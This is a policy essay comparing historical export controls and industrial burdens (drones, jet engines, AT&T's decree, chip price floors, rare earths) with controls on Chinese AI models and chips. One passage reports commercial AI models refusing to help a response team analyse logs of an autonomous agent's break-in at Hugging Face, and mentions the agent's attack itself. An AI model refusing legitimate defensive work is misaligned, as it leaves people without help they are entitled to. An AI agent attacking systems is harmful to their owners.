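The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement from 1987. It asks members to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of missiles and drones that can carry 1,100 pounds for 185 miles or more, according to Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016). It covers drones because people then expected countries to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction, not as cheap platforms for conventional weapons. For years the United States followed the agreement and sold its best drones only to close allies such as Britain, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*.

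China isn't a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and it sold armed drones to many of the countries that the United States would not supply. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, found that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and the United States exported only to France, according to the fuller text in Al Majalla.

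Turkey started its own drone industry after failing to import American models, and overtook China as the largest supplier by 2021. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023 in its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Turkey made about 45 of these sales, China 18 and the United States six. By March 2025, 23 countries had acquired armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025). Iran has also become a supplier, with customers including Russia and armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis.

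CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competition in the drone market. The case is stronger for Turkey, which had tried to buy American drones before it developed its own. China had its own military reasons to develop drones and would probably have had some to export anyway, but it would have faced more competition if the United States had been willing to sell.

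Turkey's success has another explanation. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, attracted customers with its low price, quick delivery and record in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The TB2 carries about 330 pounds, far below the MTCR threshold, so the agreement did not stop American companies from offering something similar. Turkey has itself been a member since 1997. The US government reinterpreted the MTCR in July 2020 to make exports easier, but still rarely exported armed drones. Either the agreement had not been the main obstacle, or Turkey and China were by then too well established for a change in the rules to matter.

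Even if the MTCR helped to create the new suppliers, it didn't necessarily increase the number of countries with armed drones, because the United States could have sold to many of the same buyers. It increased that number only if China and Turkey supplied more countries than the United States would have, and there is some evidence that they did. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study of 1994 to 2019, found that after China began exporting armed drones, non-democracies were over four times more likely than democracies to try to get them, according to ThePrint. The United States might have refused many of those governments under any rules. The new suppliers may also create others, since Serbia and Pakistan said they planned to use their Chinese purchases to start their own programmes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones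 Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

### Why jet engines were harder to copy

The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, so Chinese companies could not buy American fighter engines for the J-20, which China developed to rival the F-22. The F-22 is an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its engines let it fly faster than sound without burning extra fuel in an afterburner, and turn sharply by redirecting their thrust.

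China tried most of the available ways round the ban. It bought Russian engines, built Russian fighters under licence and recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, International Security, 2019) reports that China spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft. But its most advanced engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew on Russian engines. At one point, Chinese engines in an earlier fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original.

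Gilli and Gilli attribute these failures to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Each can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of components. A jet engine may not work properly if one part is off by a tenth of a millimetre.

Engineers find most of these faults through years of testing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down. An experienced engineer may recognise that a part will be hard to make without being able to say exactly why. The knowledge is also spread across an organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, so no single defector could have explained how to build it.

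Even the organisation that developed a technology can lose this knowledge. When the US Navy began refurbishing nuclear warheads in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a material called Fogbank that the country had made in the 1980s, because the staff had left and there were few records. Recovering the process took about a decade. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, The Washington Post, 2019) gives the cost as at least $69 million.

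An imitator also needs the right equipment to use what it learns. Soviet spies found out how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. These barriers were much lower before the First World War. Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship in three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could adapt what they already knew.

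Gilli and Gilli may underestimate the effect of legal barriers. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law also slow copying. If so, the ban caused some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity. The two effects are hard to separate because the ban covered the same complex products. China's late start is another possible cause. The country had neglected military aviation during the Cold War, and the only combat aircraft it had experience building were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

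China has since made considerable progress. It combined its engine companies and research institutes into the Aero Engine Corporation of China in 2016 and gave the new company billions of dollars. By December 2025 its newest stealth fighters were entering service with Chinese engines, according to the Wall Street Journal article *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West* (Wong, 2025). Many of these engines were probably interim models. The WS-15 is the engine China originally intended for the J-20, and ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) forecast its arrival for around 2025.

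VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reports that in 2026 the WS-15 went into series production for a new version of the J-20, after about 15 years of work. It gives the engine's maximum thrust as 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's engine and 191 for the F-35's. The Chinese government hasn't confirmed this, and thrust doesn't show how long an engine lasts or how often it fails. But if the report is right, China caught up with the F-22's engine in thrust about 21 years after that aircraft entered service. By then the United States had already built a more powerful engine for the F-35.

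The jet engine ban has therefore produced a new manufacturer, but very slowly. The technology has spread to the country the ban targeted, and there is no sign yet that others can buy the WS-15. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that China could not take a shortcut, not that it would never succeed, so the WS-15 does not refute them.

### How AI models and chips compare

The four products differ most in how easily someone could copy them and in how many other suppliers there were.

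| | Encryption | Satellites | Armed drones | Jet engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing for a program; low for a new product based on published methods | High, but European companies already made satellites | Moderate, especially for lighter models | Very high; $22 billion in 2010–15 did not produce a reliable engine |
| Rival suppliers | Companies in 35 countries by 1999 | A few, mainly in Europe | Israel, then China, Turkey and Iran | Russia, with less advanced engines |
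| Demand outside the ban | Large and growing with the internet | Mainly customers wanting Chinese launches | 40 countries bought between 2018 and 2023 | Mainly China's own armed forces |
| Time to diffusion | Almost immediate for PGP; a few years for commercial products | Three years to an ITAR-free design and six to a Chinese launch | 18 new countries in nine years | About 20 years, and only to China |

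Like encryption software, open-weight models cost little to copy. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while Kimi K3 needs expensive data-centre chips. Open models can also fall well behind the leaders within months, whereas an encryption program stays secure for years if its method is sound. Someone therefore has to keep training new models, and a published method doesn't make that cheap, as it did for companies that used Blowfish in new products.

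Models available only through hosted access are more like satellites, because a few established companies already offer alternatives, as they did when the US government suspended Fable 5. Switching AI models is much faster than ordering a satellite, so customers can leave within days and return almost as quickly.

The market for cheaper Chinese models is more like the drone market. Turkey won customers without matching the best American drone, because many governments wanted an affordable one that worked well enough. Similarly, many developers use Chinese models that trail the best American ones but cost much less. In both markets some buyers also want a supplier that Washington can't overrule.

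Training a leading model, like building a jet engine, takes tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise early that a large training run is going wrong. Yet most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind, compared with about two decades for the WS-15 engine. AI laboratories publish many of their methods and can test an idea far faster than an engine manufacturer can. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, whereas engineers can't copy a jet engine by watching it run.

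AI chips have much more in common with jet engines. Making them takes extremely precise machines and years of experience in correcting small faults, which helps explain why Huawei still trails Nvidia. But a developer can link many weaker chips together and pay for the extra electricity, whereas a fighter jet has room for only one or two engines. A developer in Beijing can also rent chips in another country, as Moonshot did. Chip controls may therefore hold back Chinese manufacturers for many years but do much less to stop Chinese developers from training models.

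## Price floors, supply shocks and compulsory licences that spread technology

A government can burden a technology company without banning its exports, by making it share its inventions, forcing up its prices or cutting off its raw materials. AT&T's case is especially relevant to AI developers, because limits on the American telephone monopoly's business led it to hand valuable technology to outsiders.

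### AT&T's patents after 1956

The US government sued AT&T in 1949 to break up the Bell System, which consisted of AT&T, its local telephone companies, its manufacturer Western Electric and its research arm Bell Labs. Western Electric made over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. The government alleged that the system shut out other manufacturers by buying only from Western Electric and by refusing to license its patents. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court. It left the Bell System whole but confined it to telecommunications. The decree also required AT&T to license its existing patents free to almost anyone who applied, and its later patents for a reasonable royalty.

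In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) count 7,820 patents that became free, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. Bell Labs had done much basic science and wartime research, so 58 per cent of the patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, for example in audio equipment and motor vehicles.

The researchers used citations to measure whether other companies built on these patents, since an inventor had to cite a Bell patent even if the licence was free. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matching each Bell patent to patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, the year AT&T offered compulsory licensing to settle the case.

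The comparison implied that, without the decree, other companies would have cited each Bell patent 0.115 times a year from 1955 to 1960. They cited each one 0.020 more times a year, an increase of 17 per cent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 extra citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and everyone else by 6 per cent.

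The free licences explain the rise in citations of Bell's patents more convincingly than the possibility that those patents happened to cover fields that were about to grow. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they did not cite Bell's patents any more than before.

Almost all of the increase came from outside telecommunications, and the version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside that industry. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to. The decree therefore failed to open the market that the government had sued over. The licensing was intended, but it mostly benefited companies in industries that had not been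 part of the dispute, where it spread technology.

The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, spread before the decree. AT&T's managers did not want high prices to draw attention to the company's market power during the lawsuit, so in 1952 they began licensing the transistor on standard terms. They also held a nine-day symposium, including a factory visit, for more than 100 people from 40 companies. Thirty companies then each paid a $25,000 advance for a licence. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) finds that the technology spread much faster after 1952, and that both the licences and the symposia contributed. A later cut in royalties had no further effect. The companies seem to have needed permission and instruction more than a lower price, which fits the earlier evidence from jet engines that written designs are not enough.

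AT&T might have shared the transistor to some extent even without the lawsuit. Jack Morton, who led the work on producing transistors at scale, wanted to share the technology so that Bell could benefit from advances made elsewhere. Watzinger and colleagues estimate a 52 per cent rise in citations for the transistor patents, but warn that this may be too high if Bell licensed the transistor because it expected a lot of follow-on research.

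Bell's patents were already public documents, so the decree only had to remove a legal barrier to using them. A similar order against an AI developer would also have to make it hand over its model's weights. The companies that received the weights would need chips to run the model, so a free licence for a very large model would be of little use to a start-up without them.

The order might also reduce the developer's own research. Bell's research did not shrink noticeably, though it shifted towards telecommunications, the only business Bell was still allowed to be in. But Bell was a regulated monopoly that could earn a set return on its investments. An AI developer with no guaranteed return might spend less on new models if it had to give them away.

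### How Unix left Bell Labs

Researchers at Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969. In the usual account, given for example in *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, AT&T's lawyers decided that the decree barred the company from starting a Unix business. AT&T therefore offered the source code to anyone for a modest sum.

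Otis Wilson, who managed AT&T's software sales and helped design its licences, writes in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985) that the decree did not mention software, so it neither required AT&T to license Unix nor clearly stopped the company from selling it. Asking the Justice Department for a ruling could have reopened the settlement, which few people at AT&T wanted. The company instead licensed its software through the procedures the decree had set up for patents, and repeatedly said it did not intend to make software a business. Its policy was to provide software as is, without support, and to require payment in advance.

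A handful of universities had asked for Unix by 1972, and at first they got it free under simple letter agreements. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes the licence that a Dutch university in Nijmegen received in December 1974. AT&T charged no royalty, only an administrative fee of $150. The university could use Unix for teaching and research but could not disclose the code or the ideas behind it to outsiders. These terms were much more restrictive than publishing a model's weights is today. Even so, the University of California at Berkeley was soon distributing its own versions, including one for the newer VAX computers by 1979 (Salus, 2015, *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*).

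Companies started asking for Unix in 1974. Some people at AT&T wanted to set a very high price to discourage them, but the developers wanted a low one to encourage experiments. AT&T decided to base the price on the market. EFF's "modest sum" therefore describes what universities paid better than it describes what companies paid.

AT&T had reasons unrelated to the decree to share with universities. Bell Labs recruited from them and had long had close ties with their researchers, who were requesting its software by 1967, before Unix existed. But AT&T's behaviour changed as the limits ended. In January 1983, with the break-up of the Bell System approaching, it launched Unix System V as a commercial product with training and support. Universities paid $400 for it that September, and the basic charge for the next release, in February 1984, was $800. The original $150 was equivalent to about $300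 by then, because American consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1974. AT&T also charged universities $16,000 to use the system for administration.

Unix was far more valuable by 1984, so AT&T would probably have raised the price anyway. Still, the evidence suggests that the decree helped keep Unix cheap for about a decade. Without the decree, universities would probably still have received Unix, but AT&T might have charged more for it or started selling it to companies much sooner.

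AT&T is an extreme case of the developer that loses no sales by publishing because it cannot serve more customers. For years it believed it could not safely sell Unix as a product, so it had little to lose by licensing the code. The decree had this effect only because it left sharing legal. The June 2026 order against Fable 5, by contrast, prohibited foreign nationals from using the model, so Anthropic could not have got round it by licensing the weights to them. A closer parallel to the decree would be a rule that stopped a developer from selling hosted access abroad but allowed it to publish its weights. Unix also ran on minicomputers that many universities already owned, whereas few universities could run Kimi K3.

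### The 1986 price floor for Japanese memory chips

The transistor licences also helped the Japanese electronics industry get started. The company that became Sony took one in the early 1950s. By 1959 American manufacturers were asking their government for protection from cheap Japanese transistors (Flamm 1993, *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*).

In the 1980s, American companies accused Japanese ones of dumping memory chips, which means selling them abroad at unfairly low prices. The dispute centred on DRAM, the main working memory of a computer. In an agreement signed in July 1986, Japan promised to end dumping in every market and to help foreign companies win 20 per cent of its own chip market within five years (Irwin, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, 1996). In March 1987, President Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced tariffs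 of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese imports (Irwin, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, 1996).

The two governments used cost figures from Japanese chipmakers to calculate "fair market values", which acted as minimum export prices. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, objects that this method ignored the industry's learning curve. A chip factory wastes much of its early output, and its costs fall as engineers correct the faults. Suppose a company makes one million chips at a cost of $10 each in its first year and six million at $3 each later. Its average cost is $4, so it could charge a little over $4 from the start and still profit overall. A floor based on its current costs would force it to charge $10 in the first year.

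According to Irwin, some chips became so expensive that American computer makers pressed their government to remove the anti-dumping provisions, which it did when it renegotiated the agreement in 1991. Baldwin points out that about 90 per cent of the memory producers that earned unusually high profits from the floor were Japanese. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also paid less for memory than their foreign competitors. Bartl concludes in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the agreement stopped the dumping and slightly improved access to the Japanese market, but did great damage to the American electronics industry.

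The floor may also have helped new suppliers. Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 75 per cent in 1987 to 20 per cent in 2001, while Korea's rose from 5 to 40 per cent, according to the page *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The article attributes this to the anti-dumping measures, because companies like Samsung were free to charge less than their Japanese rivals. In the late 1980s the trade publication Tech Monitor also argued that the agreement had encouraged new suppliers to enter the market by restoring normal competition.

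The timing makes it unlikely that the price floor brought Korean firms into the business. Samsung started making DRAM in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. Tech Monitor reported that chipmakers had built the factories for the latest generation of DRAM in 1985 and 1986, during a glut. Korea did not overtake Japan until 1998, seven years after the price floor ended, and by then Korean chips had faced American anti-dumping duties for five years.

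South Korea's industrial policy is the main rival explanation. The government had been promoting the chip industry since the early 1980s, and in 1986 it brought Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai into a joint project to develop a four-megabit DRAM. These companies belonged to large conglomerates that could pay for years of losses. The price floor also covered EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but Korean companies did not dominate that market. Most American companies that had stopped making DRAM also did not return to it, despite the higher prices.

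Industrial policy and the conglomerates' money therefore probably got Korean companies into DRAM, and the price floor then probably made it more profitable for them to expand. It is uncertain how much of their later growth depended on those few years of high prices.

A minimum price for Chinese AI models sold abroad would be a similar policy. Foreign customers would pay more, and developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, could undercut the Chinese ones. But the policy would be hard to apply to open weights. An American company could download K3, run it on its own machines and charge any price, whereas a computer maker in 1987 could not simply copy a Japanese chip.

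The increase in memory prices in 2026 benefits every manufacturer, so it gives newcomers no advantage over established ones. It could still attract new manufacturers, but they would need years to build factories, and prices might have fallen by then.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are a group of metals used in products such as magnets, motors and lasers. In 2010 China, which mined well over 90 per cent of the world's supply, cut its export quota by about 40 per cent. The cut made rare earths scarcer abroad and left Chinese manufacturers with a cheaper supply.

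Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, examine how industries responded. They built a table of how much each industry depends on rare earths, used a language model to sort related patents, and combined this with data on productivity and trade. Industries that depended more on rare earths increased both their related innovation and their exports relative to less dependent industries. In another summary of the work, they describe a worldwide surge in innovation that made the use of rare earths more efficient.

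An industry could end up exporting more when one of its inputs becomes more expensive. In an invented example, a motor contains $10 of rare earths and costs another $90 to make.

| Stage | Rare earths | Other costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| The price of rare earths triples | $30 | $90 | $120 |
| Engineers halve the amount needed | $15 | $90 | $105 |
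| The price returns to its old level | $5 | $90 | $95 |

The manufacturer can't easily replace rare earths with another material, so it has a strong reason to find ways to use less of them. If a new method makes its motors cheaper than before, customers buy more of them. The larger market makes further research more worthwhile. Alfaro and colleagues include this feedback in an economic model, in which the new technology makes up for the welfare losses from the restrictions.

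This design is more convincing than comparing the number of efficiency papers from China and the United States, because the industries faced the same event but depended on rare earths to different degrees. But it measures only the difference between industries, which would exaggerate the overall increase in innovation if companies moved researchers from less dependent industries to more dependent ones. The model's result also depends on its assumptions about how easily inventors find savings and how customers respond to lower prices.

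The US chip controls put Chinese AI developers in the position foreign manufacturers were in when China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010. But compute is a much larger share of an AI developer's costs than rare earths are of a motor's, so a compute shortage is harder to offset. The rare-earth restrictions also affected manufacturers in many countries, so anyone who invented a way to use less of these metals had many potential customers.

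In the rare-earth case, more innovation does not necessarily mean that the technology spread. The study shows that industries already using rare earths learned to use them better, but it does not show that companies without the technology obtained it. Patents may have kept some of those companies from using the new methods.

### The cotton shortage of 1861–65

British cotton mills bought most of their raw cotton from the American South until the Civil War cut off much of the supply. The mills then turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and harder to process with their existing machines. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, finds that the switch led British inventors to develop technologies that made better use of Indian cotton.

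The British inventors concentrated on the input that was still available, whereas induced innovation usually saves the scarce one. As their technologies came into use, the price of Indian cotton recovered relative to American cotton. The greater relative supply of Indian cotton would normally have lowered its relative price, but the technologies made it more useful and so increased demand for it.

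For Chinese AI developers, the closest equivalent to Indian cotton is Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's tools for programming them make the chips that remain available more useful, much as the new technologies did for Indian cotton. The rise in Ascend prices in 2026 isn't good evidence of the effect Hanlon found, because it came mainly from higher memory prices.

After the war, American cotton regained its leading place in the British market. Chinese developers might likewise return to Nvidia if both governments allowed it. Large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Nvidia's less powerful cards suggest that many would. Ascend's software would still exist, but fewer people would have a reason to use or improve it.

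### What each burden moved

Of these cases, AT&T's patents and Unix are the clearest examples of technology reaching new users. The price floor's best-documented effect was on prices, and the cotton shortage moved production from one country's growers to another's.

| Burden | Main effect | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Order to license AT&T's patents | Spread technology | Mainly young and small companies outside telecommunications |
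| AT&T's limits as applied to Unix | Spread technology | Universities first, then companies |
| Price floor for Japanese memory chips | Raised prices; may have moved some production to Korea | Japanese chipmakers, and probably Korean ones |
| China's rare-earth restrictions | Led to more efficient methods and a relative rise in exports | Industries that already depended on rare earths |
| Cotton shortage | Moved the growing of cotton and redirected invention | Indian growers, and mills that could use Indian cotton |

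For most American computer makers, the 1986 agreement only raised the price of memory chips. IBM made many of its own, but companies that had to buy them could not turn to Korean chip makers, which were still too small to replace the Japanese suppliers.

The chip controls cut off an input, as happened in the rare-earth and cotton cases, so we would expect them mainly to produce new methods and new suppliers. Moonshot's release of K3 would be more like AT&T's licensing of Unix if Moonshot published the model because it could not serve the customers itself. Wilson explained why AT&T licensed Unix as it did, but Moonshot has never said that it published K3 because it lacked chips.

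## What decides whether a restriction spreads capability

US chip controls were in force both when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and when Z.ai fell behind with GLM-5.5 in November. An analyst therefore can't predict whether a capability will spread just from knowing that a control exists. Six conditions matter most, and all of them are testable.

### Shortages, copies, substitutes and hardware

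A chip shortage can limit how much a developer can serve users or train new models, and the developer partly decides which to cut back, as DeepSeek did when it limited its chatbot in November. If the developer first closes sign-ups but keeps to its release schedule, it is short of serving capacity and loses few sales by publishing its models. If its next model is late, it has less to publish.

Whether a restriction spreads capability also depends on how easily outsiders can copy the product. An analyst can judge this from how long an unconnected group took to reproduce an earlier version. That time ranges from days for published weights and the encryption program PGP to many years for AI chips and jet engines.

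If a close substitute is already available, a new open model adds little, and users who lose access to a closed model can switch. In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models has been narrowing. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's tests between January and September 2025.

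Test scores can mislead, because a substitute has to work for the particular task. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. The team first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then finished the job with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Commey recounts. This open model trailed the best closed ones, but it was more useful to the team than models that refused the work. Analysts should therefore test substitutes on the task users care about, with the safeguards those users would face.

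Recipients also need hardware. Ten Nvidia H200 chips can hold a copy of K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. Nvidia says Alibaba's largest open model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, needs data-centre-scale computing. By contrast, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published in 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A hospital without a data centre can benefit from K3's weights only if someone sells it access at a price it can afford. To test this condition, an analyst would count the organisations that can run the model themselves, then add the customers that outside hosts could reach but the developer could not.

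### Whether investors will pay for openness

If a developer loses sales by publishing a model, someone has to make up the lost income, and for a start-up that is usually its investors. Two Chinese developers that publish their models, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts are public. In the table, MiniMax's figures come from the company's own announcement (MiniMax, 2026), and Z.ai's come from Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) and Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026).

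| January–June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan, up 400% | $116.6 million, up 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4%, down from 50.0% | 17.9%, up from 12.1% |
| Research and development | 2.1 billion yuan | $296.9 million |
| Reported loss | 2.07 billion yuan, down 12% | $358 million, down 11% |
| Adjusted loss | 1.96 billion yuan, up 12% | $293.0 million, up 111% |

Both companies' reported losses fell from a year earlier, but their adjusted losses rose. MiniMax's adjusted figure is a better guide to what the business itself costs because it leaves out share-based pay, listing expenses and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities.

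Openness can explain only a small part of these losses. Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research and development, and its gross profit was about 252 million yuan. If it had kept every model closed and sold twice as much at the same margin, its gross profit would have doubled, but the increase would have covered only about an eighth of its reported loss. Investors who are willing to pay for the research can probably also tolerate the income lost by publishing the models.

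That may change as sales grow. Hosted access brought in 86.5 per cent of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 15.2 per cent a year earlier. Z.ai's open weights let other companies sell hosted access to GLM models too, so they help its competitors in the business it now depends on. Z.ai will have more reason to protect each sale as it gets closer to profit. Analysts expect its revenue to reach 5 billion yuan in 2026, with an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

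Investors have been patient so far. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June after it released GLM-5.2 with open weights, but the US government had also suspended Fable 5 that month, and the shares later lost almost half their value. MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. With the $1.3 billion it held at the end of June, that would cover its adjusted losses for more than five years at the current rate, but those losses have just doubled. Investors' patience will be tested further in January 2027, when many early shareholders in both companies become free to sell. MiniMax's shares fell 18 per cent in a day in July when some of its shareholders became free to sell.

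Alibaba doesn't depend on new investors, but it has often kept its best models closed. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was its first major model without open weights, and the flagships that followed up to April 2026 were closed too. Jordamøn links the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Later in 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a model in this top class for the first time, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It could still sell a paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, which added image input and built-in tools.

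On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has the same number of parameters, without publishing its weights. It promised smaller open versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Cloud income evidently isn't always enough to make Alibaba publish its best model. The useful test for a company with a large business of its own is whether it publishes a model as good as the one it sells.

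### Whether Beijing permits the release

Revenue may not be the only reason that Qwen4-Max is closed. A month before its launch, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. National Law Review (2026) explains that the draft would restrict the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

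- its developer used at least 10^26 computational operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest is estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The parameter threshold matters more because four Chinese models, including K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8, had crossed it by October, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). A developer could stay below this threshold by designing a slightly smaller model.

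The top-ten test is the least predictable because the draft names no ranking body and counts specialised abilities, training efficiency and worldwide use as well as general performance. A cheap, popular model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash could therefore qualify without being especially capable.

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so K3 can keep circulating. The exclusion does not cover a model's first release, which would need a licence if the model met one of the tests. The ministry proposes to grant that licence automatically to open-source releases. A spokesperson said such exports could proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry has not yet defined who would qualify.

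Under the Chinese draft, foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app or a hosted service without a licence. The American Diffusion Framework did almost the reverse, favouring published weights. Because hosted access would be the simpler way to reach foreign customers, the Chinese draft would give developers a small reason to keep their weights closed. The difference will hardly matter if the automatic licence proves quick and reliable.

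One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. Registration does not require approval. The announcement doesn't expressly mention open releases, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that Beijing still intends to allow open releases, though the source is close to the government.

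The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), still described the additions as a proposal and warned companies not to treat the automatic licences as available. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), posted on 20 November, says the list of technologies and the scope of registration remain unsettled. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version since then.

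The draft could affect releases even before it becomes law. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models early, since anything already public will be exempt. If they did, a rule meant to limit diffusion would unintentionally cause some. Alibaba did the opposite with Qwen4-Max, keeping it closed after the draft appeared even though it had published a model of the same size before. That could be a response to the draft, but it could also be a return to Alibaba's earlier practice.

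Requiring permission for a release can also lead developers to limit what a model can do. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. The proposed ban would cover exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Both companies also had safety reasons for the change. To test this condition, an analyst should check whether a release needs a licence, how long comparable licences have taken, and whether the developer removed anything to get one.

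### Who waits longest for a substitute

We can't tell who has a capability from how many people have it. Commey compares two groups that would use an AI model with both dangerous and useful abilities. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminals, can steal a model, distill it or buy access through intermediaries, while defenders, such as small security teams and volunteer software maintainers, often can't. His analysis is about a developer deciding whether to withhold its model's weights, but the same reasoning applies to a chip control that changes how often open models appear.

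Each group finds an adequate substitute at a certain rate, written λ. Commey assumes that the rate is constant and uses 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. In any month, about 8 per cent of the adversaries who still lack a substitute will find one, compared with about 6 per cent of the defenders. Two formulas follow:

Average wait = 1/λ

Share still without a substitute after t years = e^(−λt)

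Adversaries therefore wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders still have no substitute. If the developer published its weights at the start, a larger share of defenders than of adversaries would have a capability they would otherwise still lack after a year. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

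A group's rate is the sum of the rates at which it finds substitutes by different routes, so we can calculate what happens if a chip control slows open releases. Suppose, for illustration, that open releases by other developers contribute 0.40 to each group's rate. Theft, distillation and other routes contribute the remaining 0.55 for adversaries and 0.30 for defenders. The first row of the table uses Commey's rates, and the other two use invented ones.

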